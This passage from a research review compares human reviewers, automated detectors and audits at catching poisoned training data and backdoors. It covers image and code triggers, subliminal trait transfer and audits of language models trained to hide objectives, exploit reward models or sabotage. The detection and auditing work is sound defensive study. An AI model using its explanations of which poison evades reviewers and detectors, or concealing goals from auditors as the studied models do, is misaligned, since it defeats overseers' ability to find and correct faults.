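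The same bias affects figures from real collections. Kumar and colleagues could study only hoaxes that someone had eventually exposed, so the longest-lived ones may still be on Wikipedia. In an experiment, researchers know how many samples they poisoned and can count the misses. Nobody knows how many poisoned samples a real dataset contains, so researchers can observe that people catch some tampering but can't calculate a detection rate.

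### What official guidance expects of reviewers

NIST's 2025 taxonomy gives human inspection almost no role. Its measures against data poisoning include software that filters out unusual samples and training methods that tolerate some poison, but not having people read the samples. It also describes a technique for tracing a deployed model's misbehavior back to the training samples responsible, which could make human reading more useful by leaving far fewer samples to examine.

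Other agencies expect more from people. *AI Data Security* (2025) is joint guidance from the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends that the makers of web-based datasets publish hashes, periodically download the data again, and verify that anything that has changed is clean. They should remove any altered content they find or mark it for further review. The guidance also recommends that sites such as Wikipedia freeze edits before a snapshot for long enough to review them. Its figures on the exposure of Wikipedia and image datasets still come from the 2023 research.

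Developers who use the data should check it "as much as possible" before accepting it. The guidance doesn't specify how many samples people should read, what share of poison they should be able to catch, or how to test them. The agencies acknowledge that review before a snapshot depends on trusted people who can recognise malicious edits, and that subtle edits may look valid to these reviewers but still affect a model. Data gathered from across the web has no such reviewers. The agencies advise organisations that can't check this data properly not to use it until there is a system for establishing trust.

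They also suggest that developers require anyone who supplies a dataset or model to certify formally that it is free from known compromised data. The word "known" limits the certificate's value, because a supplier could honestly sign one for a dataset containing poison that every reviewer had missed.

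## Automated detectors and people compared

Automated detectors may catch poisoned samples that every human reviewer missed. People judge a sample by its appearance or meaning, while most detectors measure how a model responds to it, so the two can fail on different samples. Software can also score datasets far too large for anyone to read.

### Outlier scores

Many detectors begin by training a model on the suspect data, including any poisoned samples. Each layer of a neural network turns a sample into a new list of numbers, and the lists from the last layers reflect the features that determine the network's output. If the network has learned a backdoor, the trigger is one of these features, so poisoned samples may have similar numbers even when a person can't see anything they share.

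The spectral signatures method treats each list as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions and scores the points in four steps:

1. Average all the points and subtract the average from each one.
2. Compute the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of numbers rises and falls together.
3. Find the matrix's top eigenvector, which is the direction in which the points are most spread out.
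4. Score each sample by the square of its distance from the average along that direction, and remove the samples with the highest scores.

A sample's score is (v · (r − m))², where r is the sample's list of numbers, m is the average and v is the top eigenvector.

The method works only if poison spreads the points out more than ordinary differences between samples do. Suppose a trigger moves a sample 10 units in one direction, and clean samples have a variance of 1 in that direction and up to 3 in others. If a share p of the samples contain the trigger, it adds p(1 − p) × 10² to the variance in its direction. At a poison rate of 5%, it adds 4.75, for a total of 5.75, so the trigger's direction becomes the top eigenvector. At 0.5%, it adds only about 0.5, for a total of about 1.5. The top eigenvector then reflects some ordinary difference, such as text length, and the scores don't help identify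 the poisoned samples.

### Clusters of activations

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) proposed a different use of the same numbers in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. They reasoned that a poisoned model may label one picture "speed limit" because it shows a speed-limit sign, and another because it shows a stop sign with a sticker on it. Their method takes each sample's activations (the numbers from the last hidden layer), sorts the samples by label, compresses each sample's activations to a few numbers, and uses these to divide the samples under each label into two groups of similar samples.

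The algorithm always produces two groups, even from clean data, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues suggested three tests:

- Compare the sizes of the groups. Clean data tended to split about evenly, while over 99% of the poison in their experiments landed in a different group from the clean samples. A group smaller than the largest plausible poison rate is therefore suspicious.
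- Compute the silhouette score, which measures how well two groups fit the points. They considered a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 reasonable, with higher scores suggesting poison.
- Train a new model without the suspect group and have it label those samples. A model that has never trained on the stickers should recognise the stop signs.

Activation clustering did much worse in 2023, when Yang and colleagues tried it on the poisoned code their engineers had searched. At a poison rate of 5%, the smaller group should have contained about 5% of the functions, but it contained 36% to 48%.

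The clustering did gather some of the poison together. In one dataset, the smaller group held 42% of the functions and practically all the poison, but only 12.25% of that group was poisoned. The poor separation may be partly because Yang and colleagues clustered the whole dataset at once. The original method first sorts samples by label, which wasn't possible here because function descriptions don't fall into a few fixed classes.

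### Patterns in training loss

Loss measures how wrong a model's answer is on a given sample. It usually falls during training, and some detectors use how fast it falls. A patch in the corner of a picture is easy to learn, so a model may reach a low loss on patched pictures within the first few epochs (passes through the data). One early method therefore flags samples whose loss is low early in training.

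That rule fails for some attacks. Gao, Peng and colleagues, in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (2025), recorded losses throughout training and found that pictures poisoned with Narcissus, a feature-only attack, had a higher loss than clean ones. Many pictures poisoned for a backdoor that works on only one class of picture, such as airplanes, also had a higher loss.

Their own detector, Telltale, uses the whole pattern of losses. It records each sample's loss after every epoch and discards the losses from before training settles down. A small neural network compresses what remains, and a Fourier transform separates the result into slow and fast fluctuations. A clustering algorithm then groups similar samples and marks the others as outliers. Unlike the algorithm Chen and colleagues used, it can return a single group if the data is clean.

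Telltale's accuracy depends heavily on both the compression and the Fourier transform. The complete method caught 99.90% of the poison in one test, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. In a comparable test without the compression, the detection rate fell to 85.17% and the false positive rate rose to 35.30%. Without the Fourier transform, the rates were 83.30% and 40.10%.

### Unusual words

Text and code can be checked more directly, because a language model can measure how surprising each word is. ONION, a detector for text, computes the perplexity of a passage, then recomputes it with each word deleted in turn. If deleting a word makes the passage much more predictable, that word may be part of a trigger.

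The weakness of this method is that ordinary text also contains surprising words. *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code in which deleting the ordinary word "hex" reduced perplexity more than deleting the trigger did. The paper's detector, KillBadCode, therefore adds up the reductions for each word over the whole dataset, and the trigger's total stood out clearly from that of "hex". KillBadCode then removes every piece of code that contains one of the words with the highest totals.

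A larger language model made KillBadCode's results worse. The detector uses a simple statistical model that predicts each word from the three before it. In one test, it caught all the poison and wrongly flagged 3.81% of the clean code. With CodeLlama, a large language model for programming, it wrongly flagged 92.87%. Sun and colleagues explain that large models use a wide context, so one strange word has little effect on their predictions. A word that was not in the simple model's training data affects its predictions more.

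An inserted line that never runs can also differ measurably from one that a programmer left in by accident. Sun and colleagues compared 20 examples of each. On average, the accidental lines made the code more predictable, because programmers write them to suit the surrounding code, while the inserted lines made it less predictable.

### What each detector needs

These methods make different demands on the defender.

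| Method | Model | Clean data | Guess about the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | One trained on the suspect data | None | The poison rate, to decide how many samples to remove |
| Activation clustering | One trained on the suspect data | None, though it helps in setting the silhouette threshold | An upper limit on the poison rate, if judging by group size |
| Telltale | One trained on the suspect data, with losses recorded after every epoch | None | None |
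| ONION | A language model trained on ordinary text or code | None beyond the language model's training data | A threshold for suspicious words |
| KillBadCode | A simple language model | A few clean pieces of code | How many words to treat as triggers |

Training a model on the suspect data is affordable for an image classifier but much less so for a large language model, where training is the main expense. The defender would have to train the model once to find the poison and again after removing it. The word-based methods avoid the first training run, and KillBadCode finished in as little as five minutes.

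### Software and engineers on the same code

Yang and colleagues compare people and software most closely because they used the same three triggers for both. Spectral signatures scored all 300,000 functions in the training data, 15,000 of them poisoned, while each engineer read samples of 375 functions. The software ran on two tasks, describing functions and naming them. The table gives detection rates.

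| Trigger | Software, descriptions | Software, names | Engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same lines that never run | 94.71% | 89.34% | 100% |
| Lines that never run, worded differently | 94.97% | 74.51% | 88.89% |
| Changed variable names | 1.42% | 29.81% | 4.45% |

Yang and colleagues gave the software an advantage that no real defender has, the number of poisoned functions. It removed the 15,000 functions with the highest scores, exactly as many as the attacker had poisoned. Its precision and detection rate are equal because both divide the number of poisoned functions found by 15,000. For each poisoned function it missed, the software removed a clean one.

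For the identical lines in the description task, the software removed about 14,200 poisoned functions and 800 clean ones. For the changed variable names, it removed only about 213 poisoned functions, fewer than the 750 that choosing 15,000 functions at random would have removed. The engineers' results on this trigger were close to guessing.

Yang and colleagues also let the software remove 1.5 times as many functions as were poisoned, and report a "detection success rate" of 99.33% for the identical lines. Their printed formula divides by the number of functions removed, so it could give at most 67%. The reported figure must therefore be the share of poisoned functions that the software found. Precision would then be about 66%, meaning that about one in three removed functions was clean.

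The results for spectral signatures also depended on how many directions of wide spread the method used. For the differently worded lines in the naming task, it found 41% of the poison with only the widest direction and 91% with two. For the changed names in the description task, extra directions made detection worse when the method removed 1.5 times as many functions. Someone who doesn't know which attack to expect can't tell how many directions to use.

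### Detection at low poison rates

Yang and colleagues repeated the test with less poison, still removing exactly as many functions as the attacker had poisoned.

| Trigger and task | 0.5% poisoned | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical lines, descriptions | 89.06% | 67.20% | 91.30% |
| Different lines, descriptions | 0% | 91.13% | 89.00% |
| Changed names, descriptions | 0% | 0% | 2.66% |
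| Identical lines, names | 46.32% | 87.20% | 87.24% |
| Different lines, names | 0% | 12.10% | 86.80% |
| Changed names, names | 1.56% | 0.80% | 25.39% |

The detection rate for the differently worded lines fell from 91% to zero when the poison rate was halved from 1% to 0.5%. One would expect such a sudden drop if the poison had stopped determining the top eigenvector. The detection rate for the identical lines fell less, probably because those lines move every poisoned function in the same direction, but it still fell by about half in the naming task.

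The exact figures are uncertain. Nearly all the figures for the two lower poisoning rates are multiples of 1/64, 1/124 or 1/125, so each of these tests probably included only 64 to 125 poisoned functions. Such small samples may explain why the identical lines did better at 0.5% than at 1% in the description task.

Low poison rates therefore make detection harder for both people and software, but for different reasons. When strange lines of code are rare, a person may still recognise one but be less willing to report it. Spectral signatures can lose the information needed to distinguish the poison, and lowering the threshold doesn't recover it.

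### When software does worse than random choice

In 2022, Zeng and colleagues compared people with five automated methods on pictures. They had each method choose 1,000 trustworthy pictures from a poisoned copy of CIFAR-10, 100 from each class. The table shows how many of the 100 pictures chosen from the attacked class were clean, so it scores the pictures kept rather than those flagged.

| Method | Cats labelled "dog" | Narcissus | Poison Frogs | Patch and wrong label |
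|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 83.3 | 90 | 90 | 66.7 |
| Closeness to the average picture | 92 | 90 | 90 | 63 |
| Closeness to a typical picture reconstructed from the model | 93.3 | 0 | 72.7 | 62 |
| Spectral signatures | 82.7 | 94 | 87 | 76 |
| Early training loss | 69 | 82 | 92.4 | 67 |
| Effect of each picture on its own loss | 72 | 88.3 | 91.7 | 70.3 |

Narcissus and Poison Frogs are feature-only attacks. Ten of the 20 results for the automated methods are worse than random choice.

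The early-loss method fails because it treats pictures that a model is slow to learn as clean, and mislabelled pictures, such as a cat labelled "dog", are hard to learn. It did even worse in a test where 20% of the pictures had random wrong labels. Mislabelled pictures made up roughly 90% of the set it chose as clean, about 4.5 times their share of the whole dataset. A person would have noticed most of them at a glance.

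The reconstruction method selected only poisoned pictures under the Narcissus attack. It relies on the features that the trained model associates with dogs, and the model had probably learned the trigger as one of them, so pictures with the trigger looked like the best examples of the class.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that people are far better than the automated detectors when labels are wrong, but worse than most of them when only the features have changed. The people and the detectors worked on different poisoned sets drawn from CIFAR-10, with different poison rates. To compare them, the researchers take the poison rate in the samples that were kept and divide it by the poison rate in the whole dataset. A score of 100% is no better than random choice, and 0% means that no poison remains in the kept samples.

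For random wrong labels, the inspectors' average rates give a score of about 10%, compared with 20% for the best automated method and 96.5% to 451% for the other four. This supports the first half of the conclusion, particularly since the software had the easier task: it only had to pick the 1,000 pictures it ranked safest out of 50,000, while people had to judge every picture they saw.

The second half is weaker. The inspectors' average score for feature-only attacks works out to about 95%. The detailed results for the automated methods cover three such attacks, and only seven of the 15 scores beat 95%, four of them on one older attack. Against Narcissus, only spectral signatures beat the inspectors' average. At least one published score is also wrong, because it is given as 733% at a poison rate of 20%, where a set made up entirely of poison would score 500%.

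### Splitting the data

Zeng and colleagues designed Meta-Sift to avoid these failures. It relies on the idea that a model trained only on clean samples should do badly on poisoned ones, whatever the attacker changed. Meta-Sift therefore searches for the split of the dataset where a model trained on one part, B, has the highest loss on the rest. Formally, it looks for the B that maximises the sum of L(θ(B), z) over every sample z outside B, where θ(B) is the model trained on B and L is the loss.

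Trying every possible split would take too long, so Meta-Sift gives each sample a weight between 0 and 1 instead of placing it wholly in one part. A small second network sets each weight based on the sample's loss. Meta-Sift takes a trial training step, adjusts the second network so that low-weight samples have a higher loss, and then takes the real step with the new weights.

Meta-Sift independently trains several copies of its model, and each copy assigns weights to randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred versions of each picture. It then averages these weights and keeps the pictures with the highest averages in each class.

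On CIFAR-10, all 1,000 pictures the method chose were clean under each of the 12 attacks tested. It took about 500 seconds, while three of the older methods needed 5,411 seconds just to train the model they rely on. The chosen set was still clean when the researchers tried to defeat the method by adding noise to the poisoned pictures.

This is a strong result, but for a narrower task than filtering. Meta-Sift finds a small clean set that other detectors can use as a reference, and it relies on less than half of each class being poisoned. As it selects more pictures, it starts to include poisoned ones. With traffic signs poisoned by Narcissus, it could select only about 2,000 pictures, or 5% of the dataset, with high precision. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that a set this size is too small to train a good model by itself.

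Reference sets chosen by Meta-Sift are good enough to make other detectors useful. In one test, a detector caught 89.27% of the poisoned data with a reference set known to be clean, 88.54% with a set chosen by Meta-Sift, and 44.88% with a random set.

People would struggle to supply such a set. If the professional inspectors removed everything they flagged from the dataset with wrong labels, about 1% of the remaining pictures would still be poisoned, and a random sample of 100 would be completely clean only a little over a third of the time. For feature-only attacks, the chance of a clean sample would be well under one in 10,000.

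### Detectors from 2025

Reported results for newer detectors are much better than for the ones Zeng and colleagues tested in 2022. Gao and colleagues say that Telltale caught at least 95.52% of poisoned samples in all their evaluations and wrongly flagged at most 0.61% of clean samples, but their detailed results include a few exceptions. Telltale caught 94.65% of poisoned samples among recordings of spoken digits, and it wrongly flagged up to 1.97% of clean samples when tested on an attack designed to defeat detectors.

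They also ran two detectors from 2023, ASSET and CT, on the same data. Unlike Telltale, both need a set of clean samples. Each table cell gives the detection rate, then the false positive rate.

| Data | ASSET | CT | Telltale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 90.72%, 1.46% | 12.00%, 8.31% | 95.52%, 0.61% |
| Patch that works on only one class | 73.38%, 37.52% | 96.80%, 2.35% | 97.55%, 0.45% |
| Attack designed to defeat detectors | 65.34%, 24.61% | 93.45%, 4.90% | 95.33%, 1.97% |
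| No poison | none to find, 37.02% | none to find, 6.59% | none to find, 1.24% |

The Narcissus result matters because people missed most feature-only poison in the 2022 experiment, which included three versions of this attack. However, the result rests on only 25 poisoned pictures out of 50,000, the 0.05% poison rate that Gao and colleagues used. Telltale caught about 24 of them but would also have flagged about 305 clean pictures, so only about one in 14 flagged pictures would have been poisoned. A person who checked the flagged pictures by eye would probably dismiss most of the poisoned ones as harmless.

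Telltale is therefore much better at removing poisoned pictures than at showing whether a dataset was poisoned. Losing 305 clean pictures out of 50,000 hardly matters to a developer who only wants to remove poison. But Telltale flagged about 620 pictures in entirely clean data, nearly twice as many as in the dataset with 25 poisoned ones, so a developer can't tell from the number of flags whether an attack took place.

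KillBadCode has the same weakness. Sun and colleagues tested it on five attacks in each of four programming tasks, with 1% of the code poisoned. On average, it caught 100% of the poisoned code and wrongly flagged 8.30% of the clean code. At those rates, filtering a dataset of 10,000 pieces of code would remove all 100 poisoned pieces and about 820 clean ones.

The detector's perfect detection rate may also depend on which attacks it was tested on. It adds up each word's effect over the whole dataset, which works well when the same few words recur, as they do in fixed triggers. The variable names that fooled the engineers were different in every function, and that attack wasn't among the five tested.

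### How much the published rates can promise

All of these rates come from attacks that the researchers already knew about, so they could adjust a detector until it worked on those attacks. Because many published detectors are free to download, an attacker can also adjust a new attack until the detector misses it. Rates measured by other teams are more informative and often much lower.

Chen and colleagues reported in 2018 that activation clustering separated over 99% of the poisoned samples. Yang and colleagues applied it to code in 2023 and judged it ineffective against all three triggers. In 2025, Sun and colleagues described both activation clustering and spectral signatures as almost ineffective on code data in which 1% of the samples were poisoned. Gao and colleagues found that CT caught only 12% of Narcissus poison, and that ASSET flagged more than a third of a clean dataset.

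These later teams also had a stake in the results. Yang and colleagues were presenting an attack, which looks more impressive if detectors miss it. The other two teams were presenting rival detectors and had less reason to find the best settings for the older ones. Sun and colleagues rebuilt one competing detector from its published description because its code wasn't available. Its designers didn't answer their request for help, and the rebuilt version performed so poorly that they left its results out of the paper.

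### Language models as reviewers

A general-purpose language model can also inspect samples as a person does. The developer gives it each picture or text and asks whether anything looks wrong. This requires no clean data, no guess at the poison rate, and no training on the suspect data.

Results so far are mixed. GPT-4o did little better than people at finding the hidden logos in Jang and colleagues' test, but it consistently flagged pictures from most of the attacks Fazlija and colleagues tested.

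GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may detect more. But a model that judges one picture at a time would still not detect that the same logo recurs across pictures. A language model can review far more samples than a person can, which helps to find poison that is visible but rare, though it helps much less with poison that looks normal.

### Where the misses overlap

People are best at noticing that a sample doesn't make sense, while software is best at finding a faint pattern that many samples share. People caught about nine in ten wrong labels on small photographs, including many that the early-loss method would have recommended as clean. Telltale caught nearly all the Narcissus poison and 97.32% of pictures with the slight warp. People who couldn't see the labels detected that warp only 61.4% of the time.

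Some of the software's misses may also matter less than human ones. Gao and colleagues examined the 67 warped pictures that Telltale missed and found that 40 of them did not make the poisoned model give the attacker's chosen answer. There is no similar reason to discount human misses, because whether a person sees a trigger has no obvious connection to whether a model learned it.

Using both people and automated detectors would therefore catch more than using either alone, but we can't tell how much more from the published figures, because Zeng et al. and Yang et al. report totals for each attack and don't list which samples each side missed. For the differently worded lines of code, the engineers missed 11% and the software about 5%. Together they would miss only about 0.6% of the poison if these misses were unrelated, but about 5% if every function that fooled the software also fooled the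 engineers.

The changed variable names are the clearest case of the engineers and the software missing the same poison. In the description task, each missed over 95% of the functions poisoned this way, so at least 90% would have passed both. In the naming task, however, the software found 30% of the same kind of poison, so the changed names left a trace there that the engineers couldn't see.

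## Audits with tools, and data that looks harmless item by item

An inspector who judges samples one at a time can miss poison that is easy to see in a group of samples or in the finished model. Auditors may do better with tools that sort a dataset, search all of it, or test the model trained on it. The engineers who found copied code with an editor's search function were using one such tool.

### Naming groups of samples

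Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Just a little human intelligence feedback!*, combine clustering with a small amount of human judgement. Their method, LABOR, looks for poisoned samples with wrong labels in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the suspect data, including its labels.
2. Sort the same samples into groups by similarity, ignoring the labels, with as many groups as there are classes.
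3. Have a person look at fewer than 20 random samples from each group and name the group.
4. Remove every sample whose group name disagrees with the classifier's prediction.

Suppose an attacker adds a sticker to a stop sign in a training picture and labels the picture "speed limit". The classifier learns to call it a speed limit sign, but the picture still looks like a stop sign and is grouped with other stop signs. The mismatch between the classifier's answer and the group reveals the poisoned picture, even if the auditor never sees it.

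A small sample can identify a group's main class even if the group contains other classes. If a share p of a group belongs to one class, the chance that most of n random samples belong to it is the sum of C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every k greater than n/2. For p = 80% and n = 15, this gives 99.6%. Checking ten groups means looking at about 150 pictures, which takes 13 minutes at five seconds each, while looking at all 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10 would take 69 hours. The person also doesn't become less alert because poison is rare, since their job is to name what is common in each group.

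The table shows how often the trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer before and after Luo and colleagues removed the suspect samples and retrained the model.

| Data and trigger | Poisoned | Removed | Attack success before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small patch | 500 of 50,000 | 5,253 | 99.67% | 11.70% |
| CIFAR-10, slight warp | 5,000 of 50,000 | 5,327 | 99.32% | 10.13% |
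| ImageNet subset, faint noise | 10,000 of 100,000 | 28,579 | 93.27% | 12.35% |
| Spoken digits, background noise | 1,000 of 11,360 | 1,473 | 99.16% | 10.35% |
| Film reviews, inserted words | 250 of 25,000 | 576 | 92.59% | 7.83% |

A result near 10% is good for CIFAR-10, because a tenth of its test pictures belong to the attacker's chosen class. The ImageNet subset has 200 classes, so the comparable figure is only 0.5%, and the remaining 12.35% suggests that some of the backdoor survived.

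In some tests, most of the pictures LABOR removed were clean. In the first row, at least 4,753 of the 5,253 removed pictures were clean, yet the retrained model's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 93.01% to 92.70%. LABOR is therefore a useful filter for developers with data to spare, but a poor way to detect poisoning.

The number of items removed is also hard to reconcile with the reported quality of the groups. About 14% of the film reviews were put in the wrong group, so the method should have removed more than 3,000 clean reviews, but it removed only 576 reviews in total. The calculation for naming groups also assumes that people always recognise the class, which is reasonable for dogs and airplanes but less so for the lung scans in another dataset.

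LABOR doesn't work against clean-label attacks, because the group's name matches the label. Luo and colleagues suggest combining it with an automated detector for those attacks.

### Judging the model instead of the data

People can also look for a backdoor without seeing any training data. In *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) asked 15 people to decide whether each of 50 image classifiers was clean or poisoned. The participants had a computer science background and a basic knowledge of machine learning. They first studied ten other classifiers labeled clean or poisoned, then worked in three groups of five, with each group using a different tool.

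| What the group could see | Accuracy | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures altered until a smoothed version of the classifier misread them | 89% | 2.5 |
| Pictures altered until the classifier itself misread them | 68% | 0.9 |
| Heat maps of the parts of clean pictures that influenced the classifier | 52% | 0.1 |

The last column assumes that half of the classifiers were poisoned and that people were equally accurate on clean and poisoned ones.

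The smoothed version averages the classifier's answers over many noisy copies of a picture. This makes it insensitive to tiny changes, so an alteration that fools it has to be large and tends to look like something recognizable. With poisoned classifiers, the altered pictures often contained patches of strong colour related to the trigger, which were fainter in pictures made with the original classifier. The heat maps probably failed because they came from clean pictures, which don't contain the trigger.

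The first two groups could also test a suspicious patch by copying it onto other pictures and seeing whether the classifier's output changed. Patches chosen by the most successful group changed the output of poisoned classifiers 97% of the time and of clean ones 6% of the time. Patches cut out at random changed the output of poisoned classifiers only 8% of the time, so the participants chose patches far better than chance.

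The researchers tested their own tool, with five people in each group and only on patch triggers. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter say the tool can't be applied directly to warps, reflections or blended patterns. No later repeat of the experiment was found.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

Language models are harder to audit because their possible faults are much more varied. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. The teams didn't know how the researchers had trained the model.

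The objective was to get high scores from the reward model, a second model that rates answers during training, by exploiting its errors. The researchers had added training documents that described these supposed errors, such as rating recipes higher when they include chocolate. The model learned to act on them, including some that its later training had never rewarded.

The three teams with access to the model's internal parameters and training data all found the objective. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not. The successful teams' techniques included analyzing the model's internal features, trying unusual prompts and searching the training data.

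Searching worked well here because the data contained an explanation of the behaviour, and auditors could use the odd behaviour to choose search terms. A team that noticed chocolate in a strange recipe could search for related text and find a document about reward models. Someone reading documents at random would probably not have found such a document, and even then might have taken it for an ordinary article about AI research.

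The exercise doesn't measure how much each kind of access helped. Even if access made no difference, a single failure among four teams would fall on the team with the least access a quarter of the time. The teams investigated only one model, so the exercise also gives no false positive rate. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) notes that Marks and colleagues later analysed eight auditing techniques.

### Automated auditors

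*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes a language model built to automate these investigations using chat, data analysis and tools for examining another model's internal workings. The model solved the same auditing game 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and it often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis.

Running many copies and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. If the runs were independent, four would be enough for a 43% chance that at least one was right. Much of the remaining difficulty is therefore probably in recognising which finding is correct, and a human auditor might help with that.

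*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated auditor on a much larger collection of 56 models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country. The researchers had also trained the models not to confess. The auditor, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, without seeing the training data. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any matched the hidden behaviour.

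| Tools available to the auditor | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many unfinished texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many prepared openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus conversations collected by another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changes to the model's internal signals meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

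The three best tools used another language model to write a wide variety of prompts. When the auditor had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Some tools made the auditor perform worse. Sheshadri and colleagues found that even when a tool could produce good evidence, the auditor might rarely use the tool, fail to separate the evidence from noise, or draw the wrong conclusion from it.

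Audit results also depended on how a model had learned its behaviour. Half of the models had trained on documents describing the behaviour and half on conversations demonstrating it. The best tool exposed over 80% of the models trained on documents. It helped much less with those trained on conversations, and hardly at all when the researchers had trained them more strongly against confessing. The model in the original auditing game had also learned about its objective from documents, so the teams there may have had a relatively easy target. Poison in a fine-tuning set would more often be sample conversations.

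These success rates don't measure how often the auditor would report a fault in a clean model, because every model tested had a fault. Allowing ten guesses also makes success easier, since an auditor that always suggested common faults such as flattery would sometimes be right.

A smaller test included clean models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person work with an automated auditor to examine five models. The pair identified all three that the researchers had trained to sabotage the AI company Anthropic, and flagged neither of the two benign ones. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their behaviour. Three detections in three attempts are weak evidence of a high detection rate, and two correctly cleared models are even weaker evidence of a low false-positive rate.

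### When no sample is wrong

In the auditing game, a search could succeed because some documents contained relevant text. But training data can change a model without containing anything a reader would connect with the change. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) describe this effect in *Subliminal Learning*.

In the main experiments, a "teacher" model with a trait such as a preference for owls generated lists of numbers. The researchers filtered the lists and trained a "student" model on them. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. The same effect appeared with other traits and when the teacher generated code instead of numbers.

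A reader of the data sees only numbers. Cloud and colleagues looked through it by hand and found nothing that referred to the trait. Language models asked to classify the data couldn't reliably detect the trait either, and a model that read many of the examples in a prompt, without training on them, didn't pick it up. The manual inspection was informal, so it doesn't give a detection rate like those in the experiments with pictures and text, but it's hard to see what a reader could have used as a clue.

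The effect depends on the teacher and the student sharing a base model. To see why in a simplified calculation, suppose both start with the same parameters, and training on the trait changes the teacher's parameters by a small amount d. For any input x, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J(x)d, where J(x) is a table of how much each part of the output changes with each parameter.

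If the student takes a small step towards copying the teacher's output, its parameters move in the direction J(x)ᵀJ(x)d. The overlap between this step and the teacher's original change is

dᵀJ(x)ᵀJ(x)d = |J(x)d|²,

which can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher's trait, or at least not away from it, whatever x happens to be about. This works because the same J(x) applies to both models. If the student starts from different parameters, its outputs respond to them differently, and the overlap can be positive or negative.

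The experiments are consistent with this account. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* that the effect fell almost to zero when a model called Qwen trained on data written by GPT-4o. But using a different base model doesn't protect against poisoning in general. They also found that some poisoned instruction data affected models from other families and survived every data-level defence they tested, though audits of the trained model sometimes flagged a problem.

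### Why reading more does not help

Inspecting more samples, the usual remedy for a low detection rate, makes inspectors more likely to see one with a visible fault. It can't help when every sample is acceptable by itself.

A fine-tuning set could contain 1,000 requests for a good novel, each answered with a respectable book, but with 400 of the books from the same publisher. A reviewer who checks whether each answer is reasonable will accept all 1,000, because the fault is in the proportions. Counting the books by publisher would reveal this immediately, but the reviewer would first have to think of doing so.

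Suppose each poisoned sample seems more suspicious than a clean one by only 0.01 standard deviations, which is a sensitivity index (d′) of 0.01. An inspector who wrongly flags 5% of clean samples would flag about 5.1% of poisoned ones. Removing the flagged samples would leave about 95% of the poison, however many samples the inspector read.

Suppose software gives each sample a suspicion score and averages the scores. The d′ for telling a fully poisoned collection of n independent samples from a clean one is √n times the d′ for a single sample. If the single-sample d′ is 0.01, the d′ for 40,000 samples would be 200 × 0.01 = 2, enough for a useful alarm. This requires a score that picks up the difference between poisoned and clean samples, and a clean collection for comparison. Even then, the average doesn't show which samples to remove.

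If d′ for each sample is exactly zero, multiplying it by √n still gives zero. People reading the number lists are in roughly this position. The lists may differ statistically from those of an ordinary model, but the difference that affects the student depends on the parameters it shares with the model that wrote them, and people perceive nothing of that difference that they could combine across samples. Knowing which model wrote the data would help a developer more than reading it, and that information has to come from records kept outside the samples.

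### What clinicians and developers notice

Even when training data looks harmless, a reviewer may notice that the trained model behaves badly. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks*. They replaced a small share of a large training collection with false medical information and trained models on the result. Clinicians read text from poisoned and clean models without knowing which kind had produced it, and marked passages that could harm patients.

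The clinicians found more harmful passages in text from the poisoned models, even when only 0.001% of the training tokens were false. The standard medical tests showed no such difference.

This worked because the researchers could compare many passages from clean and poisoned models. Clean models also make medical mistakes, so one dangerous answer doesn't show that anyone poisoned the data. A hospital with only one model would need a trusted model to compare it with, or would at least need to know how often clean models make such mistakes.

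Alber and colleagues also built an automated check that compares medical statements with a database of established relationships. It caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines the detection rate with precision, and these figures imply a precision of about 80%, so roughly one in five flagged passages was harmless. A check like this can protect patients from false statements even when no one knows where they came from.

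People are less likely to notice faults when they are using a model to complete a task. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2024) studied 30 professional developers as they wrote programs. Some used a poisoned assistant that produced whole blocks of code on request, some used a poisoned tool that completed their code as they typed, and some had no AI tool.

Developers with the first kind of assistant were the most likely to include insecure code. Insecure code can still work, so a developer who checks only whether it runs will accept it. The developers' performance is probably a better guide than the clinicians' to what ordinary users would report, because the developers had a program to finish, whereas the clinicians had been asked to look for harm. No later repeat of the experiment with developers was found.

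### From one bad answer to the poisoned files

When somebody notices a bad answer, they can use it to start searching the training data. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) introduces CodeTracer, a tool for doing this. Given a report of insecure code from a programming assistant, a language model describes what makes the code unsafe. Software then picks out the 500 training files most similar to it, and the language model checks them for the same fault.

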